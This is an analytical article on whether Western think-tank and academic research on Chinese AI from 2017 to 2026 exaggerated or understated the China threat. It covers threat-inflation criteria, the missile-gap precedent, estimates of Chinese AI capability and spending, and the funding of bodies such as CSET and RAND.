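# Did Western research on Chinese AI exaggerate or understate the China threat?

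## What does it mean to inflate or deflate the China threat in AI?

Since 2017, researchers at Western think tanks, universities and government commissions have advised policymakers on how capable Chinese artificial intelligence is and what Beijing wants from it. Most of these researchers work in the United States, and few of their readers can check the Chinese sources. Critics have faulted this China-focused AI policy research both for making China look more dangerous than the evidence supported and for making it look less dangerous.

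The starting point was the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, published in 2017 with the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that year. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that ranked the technological contest as equal to the space race or above it. The race narrative, in which the United States and China compete for a decisive lead in AI that only one can hold, grew from such comparisons. The plan is evidence of what the Chinese government wanted, which is easy to confuse with how good Chinese AI was in 2017, but it is poor evidence of the latter.

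### The two charges

Critics who see inflation argue that Washington misread a fairly ordinary industrial policy. Beijing treats AI somewhat like electricity, as a tool for every industry. Its main national plan for using AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state race to AGI would require. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely complained of a "large gap" between what China says and does about AI and what American hawks claim. A similar article in The Wire China faulted commissions and prominent think tanks for urging Washington to start a state-run AGI project. On this account, companies then repeated the hawks' claims, some to win defence contracts and others to fend off safety rules. "Attach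 the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, describing how Washington works.

Critics who think the threat was deflated start from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that startled Western observers in January 2025. Omaar (2025) argues in *DeepSeek Is a Reality Check Washington Can't Afford to Get Wrong* that the model showed Chinese capabilities were advancing faster than Western conventional wisdom held, and that the worst response would be to treat it as an anomaly. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* adds that anyone who looked could have seen it coming, since published articles had already described the company's pursuit of AGI and even its new offices. Others in this camp think analysts also misjudged China's aims. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's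 AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, that the Communist Party only appears indifferent to AGI. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and it expects firms such as Alibaba to turn breakthroughs into products at scale.

The charges of inflation and deflation are aimed at different targets. Critics of inflation name commissions, think tanks and companies. Among critics of deflation, Omaar criticizes a general climate of opinion. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong and the angriest list of failed forecasts, criticizes people worried about AI safety and quotes podcasts, forum comments and tweets. Bad guesses on podcasts don't show that policy reports were wrong, so the charge that professional analysts deflated the threat needs separate evidence.

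### What counts as inflation

Political scientists worked out much of the theory of threat inflation after the Iraq war of 2003. Thrall and Cramer, who edited a volume of essays on it, define it as an effort by elites to create concern beyond the "scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gave criteria that a reader can apply to a text. A claim counts as inflation, as opposed to ordinary caution, if it meets any of these:

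1. It goes beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible, given how ambiguous the evidence is.
2. It belongs to a consistent pattern of worst-case assertions about matters that have little to do with one another.
3. It rests on a double standard, with a lower bar for evidence that favours the worst case.
4. It argues in a circle. The Bush administration cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

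A warning can inflate a threat without containing a lie. Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* gives the example of someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by citing burials in the Canadian Rockies. Everything the skier hears is true, but it leaves them with a false idea of the odds. The same chapter, though critical of the defence establishment, concedes that prudent warning and inflation are hard to tell apart when the speaker's job is to warn.

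A workable definition therefore leaves out motive. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supported. Threat deflation means presenting it as smaller, later or less certain than that evidence supported. The closest academic concept to deflation is "underbalancing", which Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* uses for states that fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react or react feebly. But underbalancing describes what governments do, and a government can ignore an accurate warning. Kaufmann's criteria are more useful because they can also identify deflation. For example, an analyst who treated every Chinese mention of AGI as bluster and every omission of it as candour would also be applying a double standard.

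### The missile gap, and a test

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed 62 academic publications and a selection of policy papers, and found that critics of the AI race often compare it to the "missile gap" of about 1960. The comparison shows how hard it can be to say when an error becomes inflation.

In February 1960 US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut that number to between 10 and 25, which the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) calls a "sharp downward revision". Even that was too high. A later estimate in the State Department archive puts deployment of the first-generation missile at only four launchers, all at one complex.

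The size of the error does not by itself prove inflation. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), drafted by the analyst Howard Stoertz in 1968, says that the agencies had little evidence about deployment and would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed them. The agencies also reasoned that launch sites could exist without firm evidence of them, which was reasonable for a closed country where American intelligence could collect very little.

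That defence had weakened by April 1960, when a working group of officers and analysts from the armed services, the CIA and the National Security Agency reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. According to a history released by the Department of Defense, the group's chairman briefed the director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, and the government set up a permanent group to search every suspected location. Yet the projection of 140 to 200 barely changed before the presidential election in November. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only from a satellite mission in late 1961, so the estimators still had some room for doubt. Even so, the case for calling the estimate inflated is much stronger after April 1960 than before, and it doesn't depend on hindsight.

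The Air Force kept its high estimate of Soviet ICBMs the longest. In September 1961 its intelligence chief still believed that the Soviets had about 50 launchers, and one of his four reasons was that their aggressive foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". He was inferring what an adversary had from what it wanted, which is half of Kaufmann's circle.

For AI too, we should judge a claim by the evidence available when its author made it, and consider separately how things turned out. The dispute under the LessWrong post shows why this matters. The post quoted Connor Leahy, an AI-safety campaigner, as having said that non-Western countries posed "no appreciable risk". Leahy replied that he had been describing the world of two years earlier, when only American companies were stoking a race, and that blaming him was like blaming someone who saw no recession in 2006 for the one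 that came in 2008. He was right to object to hindsight, but his comparison only partly works, because a statement about risk is about the future, and China's plan for 2030 had been public for years when he spoke.

The AI case is harder to judge than the missile case in one respect. Analysts could count missile launchers in satellite photographs, but they can't determine who leads in AI from a photograph, and the evidence for some claims may never be conclusive.

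### Four claims that run together

"The China threat in AI" is really four claims. Evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

A capability claim is about what Chinese developers or armed forces can do with AI. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) makes an alarmed claim that at least seven Chinese developers now produce systems with "formidable capabilities" in coding, reasoning and other tasks. The calmer claims collected by He and Heeks include a 2024 article's count of 61 American and 15 Chinese notable machine-learning models.

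An ambition claim is about what the Chinese government or Chinese firms are trying to achieve. Johnson and Transformer disagree about this, and better Chinese models would not settle their disagreement, because a country can build excellent AI without trying to build AGI.

The size of the threat also depends on what would happen if China led. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* raises the possibility that advanced AI will take ten years or more to affect national power, because economies and armies must first reorganise around it. If so, a lead of a few months at the frontier would matter far less than Aschenbrenner supposed.

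The last question is what the West should do, and the answers to the other three give little guidance. Transformer recounts that the Biden administration used the race narrative to justify keeping American chips from China, while the Trump administration used it to justify spreading American technology as widely as possible and removing regulation at home. A sound policy can also rest on an exaggerated warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recalls that President Truman's appeals to fear of communism helped secure funding for the reconstruction of Europe, and that the same fear fuelled the rise of Senator Joseph McCarthy.

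An analyst can be calm about one of these claims and alarmed about another. In the 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, R. David Edelman, a technology official in the Obama White House, put American laboratories at the frontier, with a lead of three, six or 18 months depending on whom one asks. He was still worried, because he thought that power lay in diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy. He recalled the despair of national security officials who realised that the United States relied on foreign hardware for its 5G networks. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow on the same podcast, called Chinese leaders "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they want AI in every factory and hospital but show little interest in AGI, which preoccupies Silicon Valley. Chan had told Congress in April 2026 that if everything came down to computing power and a race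 to AGI, the United States would hold the decisive advantage.

### Researchers and the people who use them

What researchers wrote should also be judged separately from what others made of it. The CIA's history defends the agency's analysts on the ground that they did not publish their missile estimates or compare Soviet forces with American ones; the administration's defenders and critics did that in public. But the agency was judging itself, and it admits that the estimates "contributed" to the crisis.

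In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and one of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. In his replies to *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, Lovely pointed out that the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages urging America to race for it. He added that he was not asserting the opposite of Helberg's claim, only that the evidence was missing. Helberg's claim was therefore absent from the report, even though he was one of the people responsible for it.

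These are the bodies whose work comes up most often:

- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, studies and translates Chinese technical and policy documents. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, wrote there about Chinese routes to AGI other than large language models.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence.
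- RAND is a large research organisation with long-standing ties to the Pentagon.
- The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body that Congress created and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired.
- The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is Schmidt's private successor to that commission. The Washington Times (2025) described its report, with the intelligence firm Strider, on military aims behind Chinese data centres and models.
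- The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a standing body that reports to Congress every year.
- The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace employs Matt Sheehan, who writes on Chinese AI policy and regulation.
- The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, houses the John L. Thornton China Center.
- The Jamestown Foundation publishes China Brief, which draws heavily on Party and state documents.
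- ChinAI is a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates and discusses Chinese writing on AI.
- Concordia AI is an AI-safety consultancy in Beijing, and so an exception among these Western bodies.

This list ranges from hawks, who see China mainly as a rival to outpace or constrain, to engagement-minded analysts, who think that contact and selective cooperation with China serve Western interests. Neither term is a judgment of anyone's accuracy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is a hawk who wants America to keep its lead, but he says that China is "trailing substantially". *China's AI Strategy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), finds Beijing more interested in adoption than in AGI, much as Sheehan does. Jamestown published Johnson's piece on AGI ten days after Hope (2025), in *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, had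 described a long, patient effort to spread AI through the economy.

Many writers take a middle position. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, but granted that it reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but disputes that it has a finish line. *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a LessWrong post, doubts the consensus that China is not racing. It also doubts Johnson's rebuttal of that consensus, because the Chinese term he relied on can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI".

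### Six dates

- 2017: China's State Council publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- 2021: The NSCAI warns that the United States is not sufficiently prepared and calls for a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI.
- October 2022: The Biden administration greatly widens export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model on the day of President Trump's second inauguration, a coincidence that CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* records.
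- March 2026: Beijing releases its 15th Five-Year Plan, which promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".
- June 2026: CNAS publishes *Red Lines*, which calls advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" to American national security.

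## What did researchers say about Chinese AI from 2017 to 2022, and how did it hold up?

A Google search for "AI arms race" found fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding published *Beyond The AI Arms Race*. They quoted Eric Schmidt, who later chaired the NSCAI, as warning in 2017 that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and surpass it by 2025. They also quoted Dean Garfield, the president of an American technology trade group, who said that fears of a Chinese edge were "grounded in hysteria". Researchers began looking for firmer evidence in 2017.

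### What the Chinese army was planning

The first of the main works was *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a CNAS report on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Kania drew on Chinese government plans, media reports, technical publications, articles by civilian and military scholars, and conversations with PLA academics. She found mostly evidence of ambition. PLA strategists expected AI to become as integral to war as information technology already was, and they called this a shift from "informatized" to "intelligentized" warfare. After the AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the PLA held high-level seminars about the match. Kania thought that the PLA might use swarms of drones to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers, and that it might be more willing than the US military to remove humans from decisions.

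Kania's evidence of China's AI capability was mostly from civilian work. China ranked second in the world for AI patent applications, with 15,745 by late 2016, and had published more than the United States on deep learning since 2014. Chinese teams dominated ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, in 2016 and 2017. But she reported a severe shortage of talent and a lag in AI chips. LinkedIn data for early 2017 showed 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China. The PLA was still in the early stages of speculating about AI and experimenting with it, and had no formal AI strategy that she could find.

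The claim about ambition has held up well. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) surveyed 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020 and found that the PLA imagined a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomous weapons. The weakest passage in Kania's report is in the executive summary, where she wrote that because China "may possess the potential" to equal or surpass the United States in AI, the US military must recognise the PLA as a true peer competitor. China's potential in AI doesn't show that its army was already a peer, and the body of her report doesn't support that claim either.

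Journalists picked up the most dramatic material. Kania had credited "certain PLA thinkers" with the idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which humans can no longer follow the pace of combat. The Next Web (2017) quoted her accurately but introduced the quotation by referring to the "rising specter" of a world dominated by China's AI-powered military.

### Half of America's potential

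Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, wanted to correct the belief that China was winning. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), he built an AI Potential Index, which estimates each country's share of the world's AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100. He picked four drivers of AI development and found stand-in measures for each. He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight.

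| Driver | What Ding measured | China, % of world | US, % of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; finance for makers of FPGAs, a kind of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at AAAI, a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
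| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

Ding used the index to test a popular argument. Qi Lu, a senior executive at the Chinese search company Baidu, held that data mattered most and that China's lead in data would outweigh its weaknesses. If data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers, the two countries draw level when 48.5 + 20*w* = 124.6 + 5.5*w*, which makes *w* about 5.2. Ding gave a looser figure of over four. Either way, China came out ahead on the index only if data counted far more than any other driver.

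The result was more sensitive to the choice of investment figure. China had received only 6.6% of the world's investment in AI companies from 2012 to 2016 but 48% of start-up funding in 2017, when the American share was 38%. If Ding had used only the 2017 funding figure for the commercial sector, China would have scored about 23 and the United States about 32, giving China about 70% of America's potential, compared with about half in the published index.

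Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) presented the index result as a measure of quality. The headline had a basis in Ding's own writing, which put China's capabilities at about half of America's. But he also called the index a first-cut estimate, and figures on phone users and chip financing don't measure how good a country's AI systems are.

Ding's judgement on hardware has held up best. China's chipmakers supplied less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits, and he thought they might take a long time to catch up, if they ever did. Eight years later, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) still put the United States ahead in deploying advanced computing power.

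His judgement on research has held up less well. He found Chinese algorithms high in quality but "still lacking in fundamental innovation", and he thought Chinese academics and companies mostly applied technology that others had invented. According to a later Stanford report quoted by Wilkins in Futurism, China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". The same article puts a year's private investment in AI at $258.9 billion in America and $12.4 billion in China, so China came close to parity with less than 5% of America's private investment. State funding makes up some of the difference, but the gap still casts doubt on an index that uses inputs to measure capability.

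Ding was deliberately playing the threat down, and he told Axios that some of the rhetoric about China's advances was "overblown". But he had evidence for this in 2018, including the lower citation impact of Chinese research and a list of promising start-ups with 39 American companies and three Chinese ones. China Leadership Monitor quotes other sceptics who went further and predicted that China's challenge would fade because the country could not produce foundational innovations. They thought China was less likely to overtake the United States in AI than Japan had been to dominate computing in the 1980s. China hasn't overtaken the United States, but its challenge has clearly not faded.

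### Officials who feared an arms race

Gregory Allen went to China four times in the second half of 2018. He attended diplomatic, military and commercial conferences and met foreign-ministry officials, leaders of military AI research and company executives. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, also for CNAS, Allen (2019) wrote that American commentary on Chinese AI was far from the facts.

Allen's most surprising finding was that Chinese officials also feared an AI arms race. Fu Ying, vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, said in a speech that countries should cooperate to prevent the threat from AI. One official worried that states would attack more readily if they risked machines instead of soldiers. Another described a drone causing an unintended escalation, Allen told Vincent (2019) of The Verge. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank favoured something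 like arms control, but said AI would be very hard to monitor because it was cheap and spread easily.

Allen did not take this as proof of restraint. He wrote that most Chinese leaders saw greater military use of AI as inevitable and were "aggressively pursuing it". In early 2018, the National University of Defense Technology had set up two AI and robotics centres, each with more than 100 research staff, making them one of the largest government efforts in the world, although Google's DeepMind alone had about 700 staff. China had also backed a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but defined them so narrowly that Allen thought the ban would be useless. He pointed out that states have often lamented an arms race while taking part in it.

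Allen reported that a Tsinghua University study ranked China first in the world for AI papers, patents and venture capital, but that Chinese leaders saw major weaknesses in top talent, technical standards, software platforms and semiconductors. He agreed that China was among the world's leaders in AI and noted how much it owed to foreigners. For example, the drone maker DJI developed all its flight software in Palo Alto.

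One estimate in Allen's report held up badly. He wrote that China's national and local governments did not disclose their total spending on AI, but that it was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". As evidence, he cited at least two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion.

### How much was Beijing spending?

The best-known number came from General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force, who in July 2018 estimated total spending on AI systems in China at $12 billion for 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish a method. She also did not say that the money was public or for research, but commentators often treated it as public research funding. An article in The Hill compared the $70 billion with the about $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to invest in AI research.

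Some researchers were already doubtful. Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019), in *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, wrote that it was unclear how much of the announced money Chinese governments were really spending, or who was providing it. Three months later, in December 2019, Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET paper, tried to produce a number for 2018. They worked as follows, at 6.9 yuan to the dollar:

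1. They took the Ministry of Finance's accounts, which showed 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) of public spending on research and development. Of this, 64.9 billion went to basic research and 371.8 billion to applied research and development.
2. To find AI's share of basic research, they searched a database of grants from the National Natural Science Foundation for terms such as "machine learning". The search returned 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the total. The foundation's own figures gave 1.2% for AI alone and 3.2% with automation. They settled on 1–3%, or $90–290 million.
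3. For applied work they read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, with 594 sub-projects. A strict test, which looked for explicit mentions of AI or intelligent systems, found 22. A generous test that also let in words such as "smart" and "robot" found 85. The calls gave no budgets for sub-projects, so the authors assumed equal shares within each programme. This put AI at 3–13% of the money. They cut the top to 10% because much of the rest was robot hardware and "smart" infrastructure. The result was $1.6–5.4 billion.
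4. For the military they started with 308.8 billion yuan that the ministry had not assigned to any purpose. They treated all of it as military, which they thought highly unlikely, and counted 60% of it as research and development. Then they assumed that AI's share was between 1% and 10%. This gave $300 million to $2.7 billion.

Acharya and Arnold estimated the total at $2.0–8.4 billion. They had "very low certainty" in this estimate and asked readers to take away only the order of magnitude. They were much more confident that China was not spending tens of billions.

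The estimate was uncertain, but there was good reason to be sure of its ceiling. China's entire reported public research budget was about $63 billion. Even $20 billion for AI would have been almost a third of it, and China was also funding many other technologies. The $70 billion in General Jamieson's forecast, read as public research spending, would have exceeded the whole budget. The ceiling also holds if the least certain assumption changes. Keeping 13% in the third step would have raised the top of the range to about $10 billion.

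The low end of the range is less certain because that military figure includes all the unassigned money. The true amount could be smaller.

Much of the confusion came from guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds. A government puts in some money, announces a large fundraising target and hopes private investors will supply the rest. Acharya and Arnold found 48 funds that plausibly dealt with AI or other strategic technologies, with targets totaling $628 billion. Guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of their targets, which would leave these with at most $209 billion. At the fast pace of one well-documented chip fund, they would invest about a fifth of that, or $40 billion, in a year. Most of it would go to other technologies, so AI's share came to between $2 billion and $8 billion a year, at most about an eightieth of the $628 billion. Little of that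 was for research, and Acharya and Arnold suspected that the real total for AI was lower.

The two regional commitments Allen mentioned were very probably those of Shanghai and Tianjin, which had each announced an AI guidance fund of 100 billion yuan. Shanghai's fund opened in August 2019 with a tenth of its target. The CSET estimate doesn't strictly refute Allen, because he wrote about AI spending in general, which could include purchases such as surveillance systems. But he was wrong to say "clearly", because he was relying on announced targets.

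For fiscal year 2020, the US government planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research and about $4 billion at the Pentagon, so the two governments were spending on a similar scale. The finding got some press attention, including the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. But the CSET range covered a single year, and it is a mistake to quote it as a description of China today. By early 2025, Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded that of American federal and state governments, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*.

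### Predictions of Chinese supremacy

The boldest claims came from an essay by two eminent men. Allison, a Harvard political scientist, first published it in The National Interest as *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* (Allison 2019), where he thanked a prominent technology industry leader he had been working with, who had asked not to be named. A new version, *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (Allison and Schmidt 2020), appeared the following August. In both versions, the stated purpose was to "sound an alarm" over the prospect of China overtaking the United States in applying AI during the next decade.

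They combined Schmidt's experience of technology with Allison's experience of national security. According to He and Heeks, they cited Chinese advantages including a larger population to supply data, a bigger domestic market, cheaper talent and a state willing to direct industry. Kania had listed several of these in 2017 as reasons China might succeed. In a newspaper column the same month, Schmidt and Allison (2020) also cited the pandemic, which they said had shown how well each country could use AI on real problems. One emergency is weak evidence for this, since a country's response to a virus depends on much besides its software.

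Allison and Schmidt's essay is harder to dismiss than its title suggests. Their claim was about applying AI, so the American lead in the best models doesn't refute it, and the decade they were forecasting ends in 2030. They also thought the United States could win. Schmidt's 2017 forecast was bolder and has failed on the usual measure, since American developers were still ahead at the frontier in 2026. At the time, he told people who doubted the Chinese education system "you're wrong", according to the NZ Herald, whereas the CNAS researchers considered recruiting top talent a hurdle for China.

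Schmidt's commission, the NSCAI, published its final report in 2021. The commissioners stressed the threat from Chinese AI, including the military threat, though, as He and Heeks observe, they did not use the phrase "AI cold war". Critics have since made the report their standard example of the influence of technology companies' interests. The report's main warning, that America was not sufficiently prepared, is hard to assess because it depends on what America should be prepared for. Better figures on Chinese AI would only partly answer that question.

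### What was known about Chinese military AI

Researchers agreed more about the PLA's intentions than about its equipment. Ding found that material evidence of military AI was limited in 2018, and that Chinese academic writing on it was mostly abstract and often about American projects. He thought the first military uses might serve fairly limited, defensive aims. Allen added the two new research centres and an armed drone, the Blowfish A2, which its maker had sold to the United Arab Emirates. The maker advertised the drone as able to carry out precision strikes autonomously, but an advertisement is weak evidence of how autonomous a weapon is.

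Kania's (2020) *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, written for Brookings, was more cautious than her first report. She found that weapons that Chinese sources called autonomous or "intelligentized" had so far built on existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was hard to evaluate. In a journal article, Kania (2021) noted that her understanding of "intelligentized" warfare had changed since she first wrote about it in 2017.

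CSET researchers took another approach in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), which studied what the PLA was buying. Procurement is better evidence than military theory because an army has to pay for what it orders, whereas officers writing theory may be describing wars they expect in twenty years. Procurement records still can't show whether a system works once soldiers have it, and public records probably leave out secret purchases.

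Later evidence suggests that the PLA had trouble turning its plans into weapons. A 2024 review cited by He and Heeks examined Chinese-language articles by military experts. Most of these experts saw significant barriers to using AI in the PLA and expected the United States to keep its lead in military AI. Chinese officers who want bigger budgets, like their American counterparts, have a reason to stress such gaps. But the review drew on the same kind of source as Kania's first report, so anyone who accepts PLA writing as evidence of ambition should also take its descriptions of weakness seriously.

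### Did the researchers sort into camps?

These researchers disagreed less than the later quarrel would suggest. Kania commented on Ding's draft, and he credited her with his description of China's "brute force" approach to semiconductors. She and Allen had written an article together in 2017. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai 2020), a CSET brief she co-wrote in January 2020, warned that there was no easy answer to who was leading.

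The findings also don't divide neatly by institution, though who funded the researchers is a separate question. CNAS, a defence think tank, published both the warning about a peer competitor and the finding that Chinese officials feared an arms race. CSET, which also studies security, produced the estimate that undercut the most alarming figure for Chinese spending. Ding, the sceptic, wrote that China's strategy could set off military competition over AI.

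The researchers' methods are a better guide. Those who counted grants or read PLA journals usually gave a range or listed China's weaknesses. Schmidt, who relied on his own experience, made the firmest predictions. Allen is an exception, since he did careful fieldwork and still took announced budgets at face value. The sceptics' most common mistake was to treat China's weakness in original research, which they correctly saw in 2018, as a lasting feature of the Chinese system.

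| Claim | Date | Evidence then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025 (Schmidt) | 2017 | Personal judgement | Wrong about the best models, though the gap became small |
| The PLA is preparing for "intelligentized" warfare (Kania) | November 2017 | Official plans and military writing | Right about ambition; most Chinese experts in a 2024 review still saw significant barriers |
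| The PLA is a true peer competitor (Kania) | November 2017 | Mostly civilian progress and China's potential | Went beyond the evidence; her 2020 paper was more cautious |
| China has about half of America's AI potential (Ding) | March 2018 | Eight stand-in measures, mostly of inputs | The lag in computing power lasted; the gap in AI performance nearly closed |
| Chinese officials fear an AI arms race (Allen) | February 2019 | Speeches and private meetings | Unresolved; China was pursuing military AI at the same time |
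| Chinese governments spend tens of billions of dollars on AI (Allen) | February 2019 | Announced commitments | Very doubtful; Shanghai's fund opened with a tenth of its target |
| Public AI research spending was $2.0–8.4 billion in 2018 (Acharya and Arnold) | December 2019 | Budget accounts, grants and funding calls | The ceiling is convincing; the exact range is uncertain and now out of date |
| China may overtake America in applying AI within a decade (Allison and Schmidt) | August 2020 | Experience and a list of Chinese advantages | Open until 2030 |
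| America is not sufficiently prepared (NSCAI) | 2021 | A commission's judgement of the threat and of American readiness | Cannot be scored on Chinese capability alone |

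## Who pays for this research, and does the money predict the conclusions?

Critics on each side often attribute the other side's conclusions to its funding. Those who suspect that research exaggerates the threat point to money from defence contractors and from a foundation concerned about AI catastrophes. Those who suspect that it understates the threat point to money from Chinese donors and from American companies with customers in China. Both groups can cite disclosures, but a disclosure doesn't show whether the money influenced the research.

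A donor can influence research by paying for a conclusion, which think tanks' independence policies forbid. A donor can also fund researchers who already hold that conclusion, without interfering in their work, or fund work on one question and not another. Neither of these breaks a rule, and the researchers can be completely sincere.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

The largest disclosed grants came from Open Philanthropy (recently renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grant pages and those of Good Ventures, the couple's private foundation, list all the payments below except the biosecurity grant, which Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

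| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launch |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million over three years | General support |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Several initiatives, including a new China studies centre |
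| 2024 | RAND | $5 million and $2.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives, fellowships and research |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Several initiatives, including the China centre |

These grants add up to about $102 million for CSET and $42 million for RAND. CSET put its 2021 increase at $42 million, while Open Philanthropy listed $38.9 million for August of that year, but the total exceeds $100 million either way. It is unclear how much of RAND's money went to research on China. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the China centre as one of four uses of the October 2023 gift but doesn't give the centre's share.

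Open Philanthropy let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, spend all its gifts to RAND as he saw fit. Matheny had been CSET's founding director, and in 2019 the foundation's staff wrote that they would need to reconsider their support for CSET if he left. He left for the Biden White House in 2021, and the foundation gave CSET the $38.9 million anyway. But it also funded RAND after he moved there, and explained its first gift partly by how impressed its staff had been with his earlier work. This is strong evidence that the foundation chose people it trusted.

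Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for launching CSET don't look like a plan to inflate the China threat. According to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation's staff thought that security officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority" and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. They took the first point from *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. They also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and lead to premature regulation.

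Critics say the result was hawkish all the same. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) charges that think tanks aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by calculation and worries about AI catastrophes, presented AI as a new arms race. It also claims that the export controls of October 2022 gave every sign of having been "carefully directed" by CSET. Its evidence is that officials who shaped the controls had worked at CSET and written there in favour of using export rules against China. This shows that the officials already held these views, but not that a donor paid for them.

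The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, gives a more plausible account of how a safety-minded funder could end up supporting the hawks. Some people who worried about AI safety wanted governments to control AI development by limiting access to advanced chips. At first they were concerned with misuse in general, but by about 2022 the main target had become China. If this is right, the foundation could have helped produce a hawkish policy without anyone exaggerating what Chinese developers could do, because an analyst who thinks China is well behind can still want to keep it there.

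CSET and RAND deny that their funding affects their findings. Tessa Baker, a CSET spokesperson, told Politico that CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. Jeffrey Hiday of RAND said strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. CSET's *Funding Policy* requires employees to disclose outside interests, which managers review twice a year and whenever a project starts. Managers can require a researcher to withdraw from a project.

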